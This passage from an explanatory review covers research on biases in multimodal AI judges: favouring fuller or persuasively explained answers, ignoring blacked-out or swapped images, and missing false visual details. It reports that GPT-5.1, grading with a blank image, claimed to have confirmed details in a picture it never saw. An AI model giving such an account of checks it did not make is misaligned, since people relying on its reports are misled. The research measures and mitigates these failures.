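In another pair, the answers describe a cat lying on a laptop. Phi-4-multimodal chose the more detailed answer, which describes the laptop as silver. The laptop is black, which Phi-4-multimodal got right in its own description of the photograph.

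Zou and colleagues write that judges "often" answer correctly in such cases, but they give only selected examples and no rate. The examples show that a judge can see a detail and fail to use it, but not how many wrong verdicts happen for this reason. Some wrong verdicts may instead come from weak perception.

### BIRCH and two simpler remedies

A judge that can answer correctly but is misled by the answers it reads may do better if it writes down what the image shows before comparing them. Zou and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, none of which requires further training. The judge keeps the image in all three.

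The simplest approach is to have the judge write a caption first and then use it alongside the image. This changed accuracy by between -1.8 and +1.5 points across eight judges and two benchmarks. In the park example, the caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, and the judge still accepted the invented name.

In the second method, the judge answers the question itself and uses its answer as a reference. For the park question, the judge writes that no sign gives the park's name and then picks the right answer. But, as with a written description, the judge may reject true details that the reference leaves out. One question asks for the make of a car. Both answers correctly identify it as a Volkswagen, and the one that people preferred adds that the car is probably electric or hybrid, because a charging cable is plugged into it. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave only the make in its reference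 and rejected the fuller answer as speculative. Across all judges and both benchmarks, this method changed accuracy by -2.9 to +1.9 points.

BIRCH, the method that the researchers propose, builds the reference from the candidate answers:

1. The judge revises each answer using the image. It corrects errors and removes claims that the image doesn't support, with a comment on what it removed and why. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed.
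2. It merges the revised answers into one text, called the anchor, which keeps the valid details from both.
3. It receives the image, the question, the original answers and the anchor, and chooses the better answer.

In the Volkswagen example, the anchor included the charging cable and the likely electric or hybrid drive, so the judge could check those details and chose the answer that people preferred.

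BIRCH improved accuracy for every judge on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained the most, rising from 65.3% to 75.1% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Older and smaller models gained less, probably because they made more mistakes when they corrected the answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 56.2% to 59.5%, still below the 68% a judge would score by always choosing the fuller answer.

The results for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge show why the second method and BIRCH differ:

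| Method | All pairs | Fuller answer right | Fuller answer wrong | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

Both methods reduce the bias by similar amounts, but only BIRCH makes GPT-4o much better at distinguishing cases where the fuller answer is right from cases where it is wrong. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference mostly makes it choose the fuller answer less often, whether or not that answer is right. Without either method, GPT-4o was 11.6 points more likely to choose the fuller answer when that answer was right than when it was wrong. The difference was 12.5 points with its own answer as a reference and 35.4 points with BIRCH.

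This result is stronger evidence of unused visual ability in judges than the selected examples are. BIRCH raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 19 points on the pairs where the fuller answer is wrong, without changing the model or the image. The gain seems to come from having the judge check the specific claims it will later compare. A second look at the image isn't enough to explain it, since GPT-4o also looks twice when it writes its own reference answer, and that hardly helped.

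The method requires one more pass through the model. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on a single A100 processor, the average time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

A large bias toward the fuller answer remains. When that answer was wrong, GPT-4o still chose it more than half the time, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Gemini-2.5-Flash were right on only 50.7% and 52.0% of those pairs. One cause is that the anchor can contain the same mistake as an answer. In one example, a chart shows 5,200 million likes for a TikTok user, and the fuller answer says 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied 5.2 million into the anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. The prompt for the final step makes this worse by describing the anchor as reliable and accurate.

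Another possible cause is that the anchor keeps the valid details of both answers, so the fuller answer will often resemble it more closely. If the judge counts shared details, it may favor the fuller answer even when that answer contains an error.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score the anchors for correctness. Anchors by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.38 and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, while the two sets of original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21. But GPT-5 was also acting as a judge, and if it too favors informative text, it would tend to score the anchors too high, because they combine details from two answers. Human ratings of a sample would have been a better check.

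### What the split assumes

The researchers divide the pairs according to which answer GPT-4o chooses as more informative, and GPT-4o is also one of the judges. To check its choices, they had people make the same text-only comparison on 100 pairs from each benchmark. The people agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of the pairs (Cohen's kappa of 0.82 and 0.88). The bias also isn't specific to GPT-4o, since LLaVA-1.6-34B shows slightly more of it.

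The prompt for these choices is less clear. It defines informativeness as relevance, completeness and conciseness, but conciseness partly conflicts with going beyond a minimal reply. Without the image, an answer that scores well on all three just looks like a good answer. The split may therefore measure whether a judge follows the overall impression the text makes, which depends only partly on how much information it contains.

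People have an informativeness bias of zero by definition, because their preferences determine which verdicts count as correct. But Zou and colleagues found many labeling errors in both benchmarks and corrected those they identified before testing the judges. They don't report how many labels they changed, or whether anyone reviewed the changes without knowing the hypothesis. One of their published examples lists the human choice as answer B, but the note below it gives answer A. If most corrections changed the preferred answer from the fuller one to the shorter one, they would have added to the pairs on which judges do badly.

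People may also prefer a less informative answer for reasons unrelated to the image. In one of the researchers' examples, the question asks what fills the balloon a boy is holding. One answer says a light gas. People preferred it because the more informative answer doesn't say what is in the balloon. A reader can see this without the picture, yet the pair belongs to the group that the researchers interpret as needing the image. Nobody has measured how many of the 32% are like this.

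Preferring the fuller answer is not always a mistake. If a judge prefers it because weak perception keeps it from making out the relevant detail, and the fuller answer is right in 68% of cases, choosing it is the best guess. The guess becomes harmful when fuller answers are right less often, for instance because training has rewarded answers that add invented details.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

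The judges tested by Zou and colleagues were a year or more behind the newest models when the study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, including several from 2026. Each judge also assesses a single answer rather than comparing different ones. It decides whether the answer is correct, first without and then with a supporting explanation, so only the added text varies.

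The study used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures, selected because they tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and also wrote explanations for the answers. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the reasoning it had written with the answer, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives the share of answers that judges rejected, which should be high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

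| Judge | Wrong answers: no explanation | Plain | Persuasive | Right answers: no explanation | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 28.5% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 16.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 20.7% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Average of 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 29.9% | 23.3% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

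On average, a plain explanation reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points and of right answers by 10.7. Because these changes offset each other, average accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

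c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Plain explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in d′, so they made judges more willing to accept any answer. This resembles GPT-4o's tendency to prefer the more informative answer when comparing two.

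Extra text alone did not have this effect. Generic explanations made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and explanations from another question made them much more likely to reject it. This supports the view that content matters more than length, and unlike the experiment on pairs, this test did not use repetitive padding. The effect was even larger when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into a single response, as in most answers that judges compare.

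Gemini 3.1 Pro contrasts clearly with the older judges. It rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. The increase is only six answers out of 96, so explanations seem to have had little effect. Even without an explanation, it accepted more than a third of the wrong answers, and it answered only 65.0% of the questions correctly itself. Its remaining errors look more like a failure to work out the answer from the image than text dominance. GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more wrong answers with explanations, but on a second dataset explanations made it more accepting.

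Judges in this study also used the image. When the researchers replaced it with a blank image for 11 judges under four conditions, d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations. This suggests that the judges give supporting text too much weight rather than ignoring the image altogether.

Cai and colleagues also paired 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on average, with deliberately wrong answers. Judges rejected 84% of these answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. The explanation lowered the rejection rate for 11 of the 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, whose rate fell by 7.2 points even though it answered 98.5% of the questions correctly. On easy questions, knowing the answer limits the effect of a persuasive explanation but doesn't remove it.

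The researchers had ten judges answer the question before judging, which is close to the self-written reference that Zou and colleagues tested. This raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to judging with the explanation alone. Telling judges to be conservative raised it by 25%, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3-12B improved by 22.7 percentage points and InternVL3.5-8B got worse by 1.0.

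### Confident tone

A wrong answer may also win because it sounds certain. In the park example, the wrong answer is both more informative and more confident than the right one, and Zou and colleagues don't separate the two. A judge that gave no credit for detail could still show informativeness bias if it marked down answers that admit uncertainty.

No experiment with multimodal judges seems to have varied only how confidently a candidate answer is worded. The tests of persuasion techniques come closest. Cai and colleagues had three language models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with how much the explanations misled the judges. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while packing in information, the least rhetorical, reduced it by 14.4. This suggests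 that a forceful style adds little once an explanation is plausible. But these results don't isolate the effect of confident wording, because an explanation can be fully confident without being rhetorical.

*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) varies confidence in multimodal tasks, but in a user's opinion added to the question rather than in the answer being judged. The opinion is either tentative or strongly confident, and it is correct in some versions and incorrect in others. A judge might defer to a confident user without favoring confident answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested emotional tone, which is different from confidence, by adding it to one of two responses. This changed many verdicts when the tone was added to the better response and almost none when it was added to the worse one, so the judges apparently marked emotional writing down.

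*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studies how people come to trust explanations, using a method that would also work for judges. It rewrites the same explanation with hedges such as "might" and "possibly", in a neutral tone, or with markers of certainty such as "definitely" and "without doubt". It assigns the tone at random, whether or not the explanation contains an error, and checks that the edits don't change features such as length. For the park question, the comparison would be between "the bench says Riverside Park" and "the bench might say Riverside Park". Both make the same claim, so a preference for the first when the bench is bare would come from its tone.

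## What 26 judges do when the image is blacked out or swapped

In most of the experiments on fuller and better-explained answers, the researchers changed the text and left the image alone. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues kept the answer the same. A judge scored it from 1 to 10 with its original question and image, then scored it again after the researchers had blacked out the image, swapped it or changed the question. They tested 26 models, the newest from late 2025. Four ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before it replies, so there are 30 sets of results.

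### Questions that need the image

Many existing questions can be answered without the image, so Lee and colleagues created new ones. They took images from 29 benchmarks, including photographs, charts, tables, app screens and medical scans, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three questions for each image and rank them. Twelve human reviewers then picked the best of the three and rejected it if it contradicted the image, could be answered without looking, strayed from its subject area or had no answer.

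Three VLMs (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) wrote the answers for the judges to score. The finished benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of its nine tests.

Some questions that passed the filter can be answered or guessed without the image. One published example asks whether the facade of a large logistics building is more likely textured brick or smooth metal, which most people would guess correctly. Another asks what kind of angle BAC would be if BC were a diameter, which follows from a theorem if A lies on the circle. A judge could reasonably give answers to such questions nearly the same score with a black image. Lee and colleagues report no trial in which a model answers the questions without images, so the share of such questions is unknown.

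### Four tests and two measures

Four of the nine tests bear most directly on text dominance:

- **Black image:** a black rectangle replaces the image.
- **Black image, no question:** the judge receives only the answer and a black rectangle.
- **Unrelated image:** a random image replaces the right one.
- **Added caption:** the judge keeps the image, and the question is followed by a detailed description of it, written by GPT-5.1.

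In the first three tests, the score should fall. Bias-Deviation (BD) measures how far it falls as a share of the largest possible fall:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. A score that falls from 9 to 7 has lost 2 of the 8 points it could lose, so the result is 2/8, or 0.25. A fall from 9 to 1 gives 1, and so does a fall from 3 to 1. A rise counts as zero, and the average leaves out answers that originally scored 1.

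A caption that repeats what the image shows should make no difference. For this test, Lee and colleagues use Bias-Conformity (BC), which is 1 when the score stays the same:

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A change from 9 to 7 gives 0.75. Higher is better on both measures.

Low BD values can be misleading because BD counts only falls in score. Random variation in a judge's scores therefore produces a positive BD even if the image makes no difference. GPT-4.1 mini's scores for the same input had a variance of 0.5 across three runs. If its scores were around 8, this variation alone would give a BD of about 0.06. Its BD with a black image was 0.049, the lowest of all 30 results, so there is no sign that the missing image affected its scores.

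### From 0.912 to 0.049

The table shows 13 of the 30 sets of results. The first three columns are BD and the last is BC.

| Judge | Black image | Black image, no question | Unrelated image | Added caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.751 | 0.978 | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.680 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
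| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 | 0.838 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.291 | 0.735 | 0.809 | 0.870 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.276 | 0.596 | 0.337 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 0.112 | 0.337 | 0.185 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.336 | 0.913 | 0.622 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (reasoning) | 0.177 | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.883 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.824 |
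| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.822 |
| Mean of all 30 | 0.287 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.856 |

If an answer scores 9 with the original image, blacking out the image would lower the score by about 7.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 1.5 with GPT-5.1 and 0.7 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each test has about 200 samples, which gives a standard error of up to 0.035. These gaps are therefore real, but differences of a few hundredths may not be.

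The unrelated image gives a clearer result than the black one, since an answer about a financial report is wrong if the picture shows elephants. Most judges reacted more strongly to the unrelated image. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.291 with the black image and 0.809 with the unrelated one. The five OpenAI models hardly reacted more strongly, and none scored above 0.337.

Judges are much better at noticing a mismatched question than a mismatched image. When Lee and colleagues kept the image and replaced the question with an unrelated one, the mean BD was 0.976, compared with 0.516 for an unrelated image. Even GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 with the unrelated question. The prompt explains part of the difference, because it instructs the judge to assess the answer "strictly based on how well it follows the given instruction". An answer to a different question clearly fails that standard, but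 one that misdescribes the picture fails only if the judge counts accuracy as part of following the instruction.

Weak perception is an unlikely explanation for the low scores, because a judge needs very little visual ability to tell a black rectangle from a chart, or elephants from a page of accounts. In one published case, the model being graded had to add two amounts from a budget document and compare the sum with the stated total. After the image was swapped, the judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, wrote that it showed elephants in water and contained no financial data. The judge then wrote that this did not affect the task and approved the calculation, although the amounts could only have come from the missing document.

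GPT-5.1 made a different mistake on a puzzle about numbers along a spiral. It gave the answer 10 out of 10 both with the image and with a black rectangle in its place. Even with the black rectangle, it claimed that the spiral in the image confirmed the order of the numbers. Lee and colleagues describe this as a failure to check whether the numbers come from the image. But the judge also reported a check it could not have made, so anyone reading its explanation would conclude that it had seen the spiral.

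### What an added caption changes

The caption test shows a smaller effect. A mean BC of 0.856 corresponds to a change of about one point for an answer that starts at 8. The judges' scores had an average variance of 0.8 between runs, so grading the same input twice would produce changes of roughly that size. But LLaVA-Critic-7B, whose scores did not vary between runs, still had a BC of only 0.824, so captions do change some judges' scores.

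Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, judged an answer that called a patterned travel bag a laptop bag. Given only the image, it objected that the bag looked too big to be a laptop bag. Given the same image with a caption, it accepted the claim and cited the caption's description of a "flat, rectangular shape", although the caption did not say that the bag was for laptops.

BC doesn't record whether a score rose or fell, so the test can't show that captions inflate scores in general. Some captions may also be wrong. In one published example, the image is a table of singers' vocal ranges, but the added caption describes a bald man eating in a café. If other samples have the same fault, the test partly measures distraction by irrelevant text.

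### Reasoning, size and training as a critic

Six comparisons test a model with reasoning against the same model, or a closely matched one, without it. Reasoning raised the black-image result in five of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained the most, rising from 0.113 to 0.391, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only 0.013. Qwen3-VL-8B got worse with reasoning, falling from 0.336 to 0.177.

Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally improves reliability, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the exception. This holds for the average over all nine tests but not for the unrelated image, where reasoning helped in only two of the six comparisons. Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 0.648 to 0.476 with reasoning. Longer reasoning may lead a judge to excuse a mismatch, as the non-reasoning version of that model did with the elephants, but the study doesn't test this. Reasoning alone is clearly not enough, since GPT-5.1 ran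 at high reasoning effort.

Larger open models did no better. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.141 on the black image at 7 billion parameters and 0.082 at 72 billion. InternVL3.5 scored 0.099 at 8 billion, 0.137 at 14 billion and 0.073 at 30 billion. Among closed models, the more expensive ones did do better than the cheaper ones. With reasoning, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.291, Sonnet 0.556 and Opus 0.680. The developers of the closed models don't publish their sizes, and the models may also differ in training. Lee and colleagues suspect that training explains much of the spread, because o3 did poorly despite being a strong reasoning model.

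Four of the judges are critics, models trained specifically to evaluate answers. LLaVA-Critic scored 0.238 on the black image at 7 billion parameters and 0.147 at 72 billion. Prometheus-Vision, an older critic, scored 0.167 and 0.163 in its two sizes, but its scores varied so much between runs that chance could account for most of each score. Lee and colleagues write that the critics did better than their base models would be expected to, but they did not test the base models, so their data can't show how much the training helped, only that most of the problem remained after it.

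The overall average can be misleading because four of the nine tests reward a score that doesn't change. A judge that gave every answer the same score would average 0.444, compared with 0.647 for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 0.616 for GPT-5.1.

### Whether the judges only lacked a way to decline

One objection is that some of these items cannot be judged. If a judge receives an answer, a black rectangle and no question, no score from 1 to 10 is correct. A high score might then be the fault of the format, which requires a number, rather than of the judge.

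Lee and colleagues reran the benchmark with three judges and allowed them to return "N/A" when they could not evaluate an answer. GPT-5 mini did so on 17.2% of items, Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning on 26.1%, and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%. Without those items, the judges' overall averages fell slightly, from 0.612 to 0.595, from 0.660 to 0.607, and from 0.647 to 0.605, respectively. The researchers take this as evidence that the bias does not come from forcing judges to give a score.

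The overall percentages don't show the large differences between tests, since four of the nine give a judge no reason to abstain. Leaving out abstentions also removes the items on which the judge behaved best, so the table below counts each abstention as a full reaction, with a BD of 1. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Test | BD, forced score | Abstained | BD, abstention counted as 1 |
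|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Black image | 0.11 | 8.8% | 0.20 |
| | Black image, no question | 0.34 | 87.3% | 0.89 |
| | Unrelated image | 0.19 | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (reasoning) | Black image | 0.18 | 16.1% | 0.30 |
| | Black image, no question | 0.41 | 95.6% | 0.96 |
| | Unrelated image | 0.53 | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Black image | 0.24 | 4.9% | 0.19 |
| | Black image, no question | 0.42 | 20.1% | 0.39 |
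| | Unrelated image | 0.45 | 9.4% | 0.35 |

The objection is largely right about the test without a question. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B declined to score about nine in ten of those items, so their low results under forced scoring are weak evidence of bias. GPT-5.1 was not among the three judges, but its 0.200 on the same test may have the same cause.

The objection fails for the black image alone. GPT-5 mini could have abstained but did so in fewer than one case in ten, and it reaches only 0.20 even with full credit for those cases. When given a question and a fluent answer, these judges mostly score the answer even though the image is missing.

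### Prompts that make the judge inspect each input

The judges might have ignored the image because nothing in the prompt told them to check it. Lee and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt with the same three judges. The first describes what each score from 1 to 10 means. The second tells the judge that it must examine the image, the question and the answer before it writes anything. The third sets out a procedure:

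1. Break the question into separate requirements and decide which of them depend on the image.
2. Check the image and the answer against each requirement, and take off points for hallucinations and for missing or incorrect use of the image.
3. Combine the results into one score.

Describing the scale changed little. GPT-5 mini's average over the nine tests went from 0.612 to 0.609, so the low BD results don't come merely from judges reading the scale differently. Telling judges to examine everything raised GPT-5 mini's average to 0.644 and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.660 to 0.694, but lowered LLaVA-Critic-7B's from 0.647 to 0.600. The procedure improved all three averages, to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

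The gains are larger on the tests where the image matters:

| Judge | Test | Original prompt | Examine all inputs | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Black image | 0.111 | 0.225 | 0.372 |
| | Unrelated image | 0.183 | 0.315 | 0.399 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Black image | 0.238 | 0.172 | 0.453 |
| | Unrelated image | 0.452 | 0.367 | 0.572 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the detailed results show a rise from 0.214 to 0.628 on the unrelated-image test. The starting value looks like an error, because the main results give 0.529 for that test and 0.210 for the test that removes only the question. The two values seem to have been swapped, so the true gain is probably about 0.1.

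A prompt can more than triple GPT-5 mini's reaction to a black image, which suggests that the judge could already detect the problem but didn't treat it as part of grading. Breaking the task into requirements helped more than a general instruction to look at the image, much as the BIRCH method of Zou and colleagues helped by making judges check specific claims.

The procedure has drawbacks. GPT-5 mini became worse at penalizing an answer to the wrong question (0.995 to 0.852), and its scores became less stable when the researchers wrote words from the question onto the image (0.931 to 0.885). LLaVA-Critic-7B's stability on that test fell from 0.864 to 0.735. Because BD counts every fall in score, some of LLaVA-Critic-7B's gain may come from its scores moving more in general. GPT-5 mini's gain is too large for this to be the main reason, but an answer it had scored 9 would still lose only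 about 3 points, on average, when the image was removed.

### Padded answers

Lee and colleagues also tested whether length alone sways a judge. For 200 samples, they manually added redundant or filler sentences to an answer without changing its meaning. Judges then chose between the original and the padded version, with the pair shown in both orders. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the original.

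All five judges in this test received the image, and some of them strongly favored the padded version. They were more vulnerable to padding than to the order of the answers. So length can sway a judge even when it adds no information, which counts against Zou and colleagues' claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. However, a judge that doesn't read closely may still treat a filler sentence as informative, and the prompt did not allow ties between answers with the same content.

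Newer judges may have less of this bias, at least for text. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested text-only judging in March and April 2026 with models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge, but it used a different rubric and defined the bias in terms of length differences. The paper warns against applying the result to judges of images or treating verbosity bias as solved.

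### Judges released in 2026

In June 2026, the newest models on the *MM-JudgeBias* leaderboard were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Other experiments cover some later models but measure different things.

The blank-image test by Cai and colleagues measured how well judges told right answers from wrong ones, not how far their scores fell. A judge can do worse on this test and still give high scores. The researchers also turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available, so the results don't show how the newer judges perform with full reasoning.

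Judges can also react to an image they should ignore. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, attaching an irrelevant image changed 9% to 10% of GPT-5.2's labels and 11% to 12% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, even though the prompt told the judges to disregard it. When a judge gave different labels for two different images, the label usually did not move toward the meaning the image showed. The judges were reacting to the presence of an image more than to its content. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues attached images to text-only questions, an unrelated picture disturbed GPT-5 mini's scores no more than a blank one did (BC of 0.948 for both).

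The closest recent counterpart to swapping the image is adding a false description of it. *MM-SystemOneBias* adds a short claim that contradicts the image and counts how often a correct decision becomes wrong, on tasks such as judging whether a robot completed its task or whether a product has a defect. Correct decisions became wrong in 29.3% of cases for Qwen3.8-27B, 51.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, and 18.8% on average for eight "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers without writing out any reasoning.

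The researchers also tested whether the decision models could recognize that the claims were false. On a subset of 456 items, the models rejected 86.5% of the false claims when asked about them directly, but made errors on 26.4% of decisions accompanied by such a claim. Instructing the models to consult the image first reduced the error rate to 20.0%. Most of the improvement came from items where the model had rejected the claim when asked directly. On those items, the error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.7%, so even with the instruction, the models sometimes failed to use facts they could detect in the image.

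No one seems to have published how far scores fall for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the GPT-6 models when the image is black or unrelated. Their release dates are a poor basis for guessing, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 belong to the same generation but differ by 0.72 on the black image.

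## One false visual detail in an otherwise sound answer

Lee and colleagues changed the image and kept the answer the same. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge via Perceptual Perturbation*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead kept the image and made a visual detail in a correct answer false. They checked whether judges still preferred the original answer, and also asked each judge directly about the image. This lets them estimate how often a judge perceives the image correctly but still fails to prefer the right answer. Zou and colleagues had shown this failure only in selected examples.

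The researchers use the term Perceptual Judgment Bias for a judge's failure to mark down an answer that contradicts the image. The term is broader than text dominance because it also covers judges that can't see the error.

### Two damaged copies of a correct answer

In an invented example of the test, the image shows a bowl with five red apples and two green ones, and the question is how many more red apples there are than green ones.

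- **Correct answer:** "There are five red apples and two green ones. 5 − 2 = 3, so there are three more red apples."
- **False detail:** "There are six red apples and two green ones. 6 − 2 = 4, so there are four more red apples."
- **False detail and bad reasoning:** "There are six red apples and two green ones. 6 + 2 = 8, so there are eight more red apples."

Someone who can't see the bowl can reject the answer that adds the apples but can only guess between the other two. A judge that relies only on the text should therefore detect the bad reasoning but do no better than chance when only the count is false.

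Park and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. The untrained judges preferred the correct answer to the doubly damaged one more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped by over 10% when only the visual detail was false. In that comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 69.5% of the time and Flex-Judge-VL-7B 76.6%. Both results are well above 50%, so the judges used either the image or some clue in the wording. But a judge that could identify the correct answer in only half of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 75%, so even Flex-Judge-VL-7B may have missed the false detail in almost half of the pairs.

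The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that judges rely on text. The doubly damaged answer contains two errors, which are easier to notice than one, even for a judge that studies the image carefully. A version with correct visual details and bad reasoning would have helped. If judges rejected it as often as the doubly damaged answer, the false detail would have no added effect on their decisions.

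### How the researchers made the edits

They used the same kinds of edits to test judges and to build a training set, the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset (PPJD). The training answers come from MMPR, an existing collection of preference pairs, and the procedure has four steps:

1. A strong VLM, such as GPT-5, checks the preferred answer against the known correct one. The researchers discard answers that don't match, since the better answer in a pair can still be wrong.
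2. The VLM lists three to six visual details that matter for the question but don't appear in its wording, such as colors, counts and positions.
3. It writes the two damaged versions, keeping the format and level of detail of the original.
4. An automatic check removes any damaged version that still reaches the correct final answer.

The resulting set has about 3,000 items. Almost half are general questions about images, and the rest cover science, mathematics, scanned text, maps and image quality.

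Because of the last step, changing five apples to six also changes the result from three to four, so a judge can find the error either by counting the apples or by working out the answer independently. The editing model must also carry the false detail through the rest of the answer. If it changes the count but not the subtraction, the answer contradicts itself, and a judge can reject it without the image.

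### Misperceiving the image or following the text

To find out why judges failed, the researchers asked each judge a direct visual question. If the judge also got this question wrong, they classified the failure as "insufficient perceptual capability". If the judge answered correctly, they classified it as "response-anchored", meaning that the judge had followed the text of the answer it was grading instead of what it saw. The percentages are shares of all pairs.

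| Outcome | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-Judge-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Wrong verdict, misperceives the image | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Wrong verdict, perceives it correctly | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| All wrong verdicts | 30.5% | 23.5% |

In their conference slides, Park and colleagues conclude that following the text is a bigger problem than misperceiving the image. The table shows only that more of the wrong verdicts came with a correct direct answer than with an incorrect one. Comparing the risks would also require the share of direct questions that each judge answered correctly, which the table doesn't give. If Flex-Judge-VL-7B answered 80% of them correctly, for example, misperceiving the image would be less common than perceiving it correctly but much more likely to lead to a wrong verdict. The judge would have failed on about 18% of the pairs where it perceived the image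 correctly (14.1 out of 80) and on 47% of those where it didn't (9.4 out of 20).

A correct direct answer also doesn't prove that the judge saw the detail, because it may have guessed. With two possible answers, a judge that can't see the detail will be right half the time. If every question were like this, the 9.4% of pairs with a wrong direct answer would imply that the judge had guessed correctly on about another 9.4%, leaving only about 4.7% as evidence that it followed the text. This is an extreme case, since many visual questions have more than two plausible answers, but it could reverse the researchers' conclusion. They could reduce the problem by asking each question several times and counting a detail as perceived only if the judge gets it right with the image and wrong without it.

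Even if the judge did perceive the detail, it may have reached the wrong verdict for a reason other than following the text. Under the researchers' definition, a judge fails whenever it scores the wrong answer at least as high as the correct one. Giving both answers an 8 counts as following the text, although the judge may have overlooked the one detail that differs between them. A failure caused by random variation in the scores also counts as following the text.

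In one of the researchers' examples, a judge reads the right facts but doesn't compare them with the answer. A table lists eight Nobel Prize winners for Canada in the 1990s and one for Italy, and the question asks for the difference. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered that Canada had seven and Italy three, a difference of four. People gave this answer 1 out of 5. The judge, Flex-Judge-VL-7B, correctly read eight and one from the table and calculated a difference of seven. It then quoted the wrong answer, called it accurate and gave it 5 out of 5.

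In another example, the answer's text may have changed what the judge reported seeing. The question asks which of two solutions has the higher concentration of green particles, and the answer counts nine in solution A and seven in solution B. People again gave it 1 out of 5. A baseline judge started to count the particles and noted that the number for solution B might be wrong, but then went back to the answer's numbers and gave it 5. Such a judge might count correctly if asked directly, without an answer to grade, so a correct count there doesn't guarantee that it perceived the image correctly while grading.

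### Training a judge to rank the three answers

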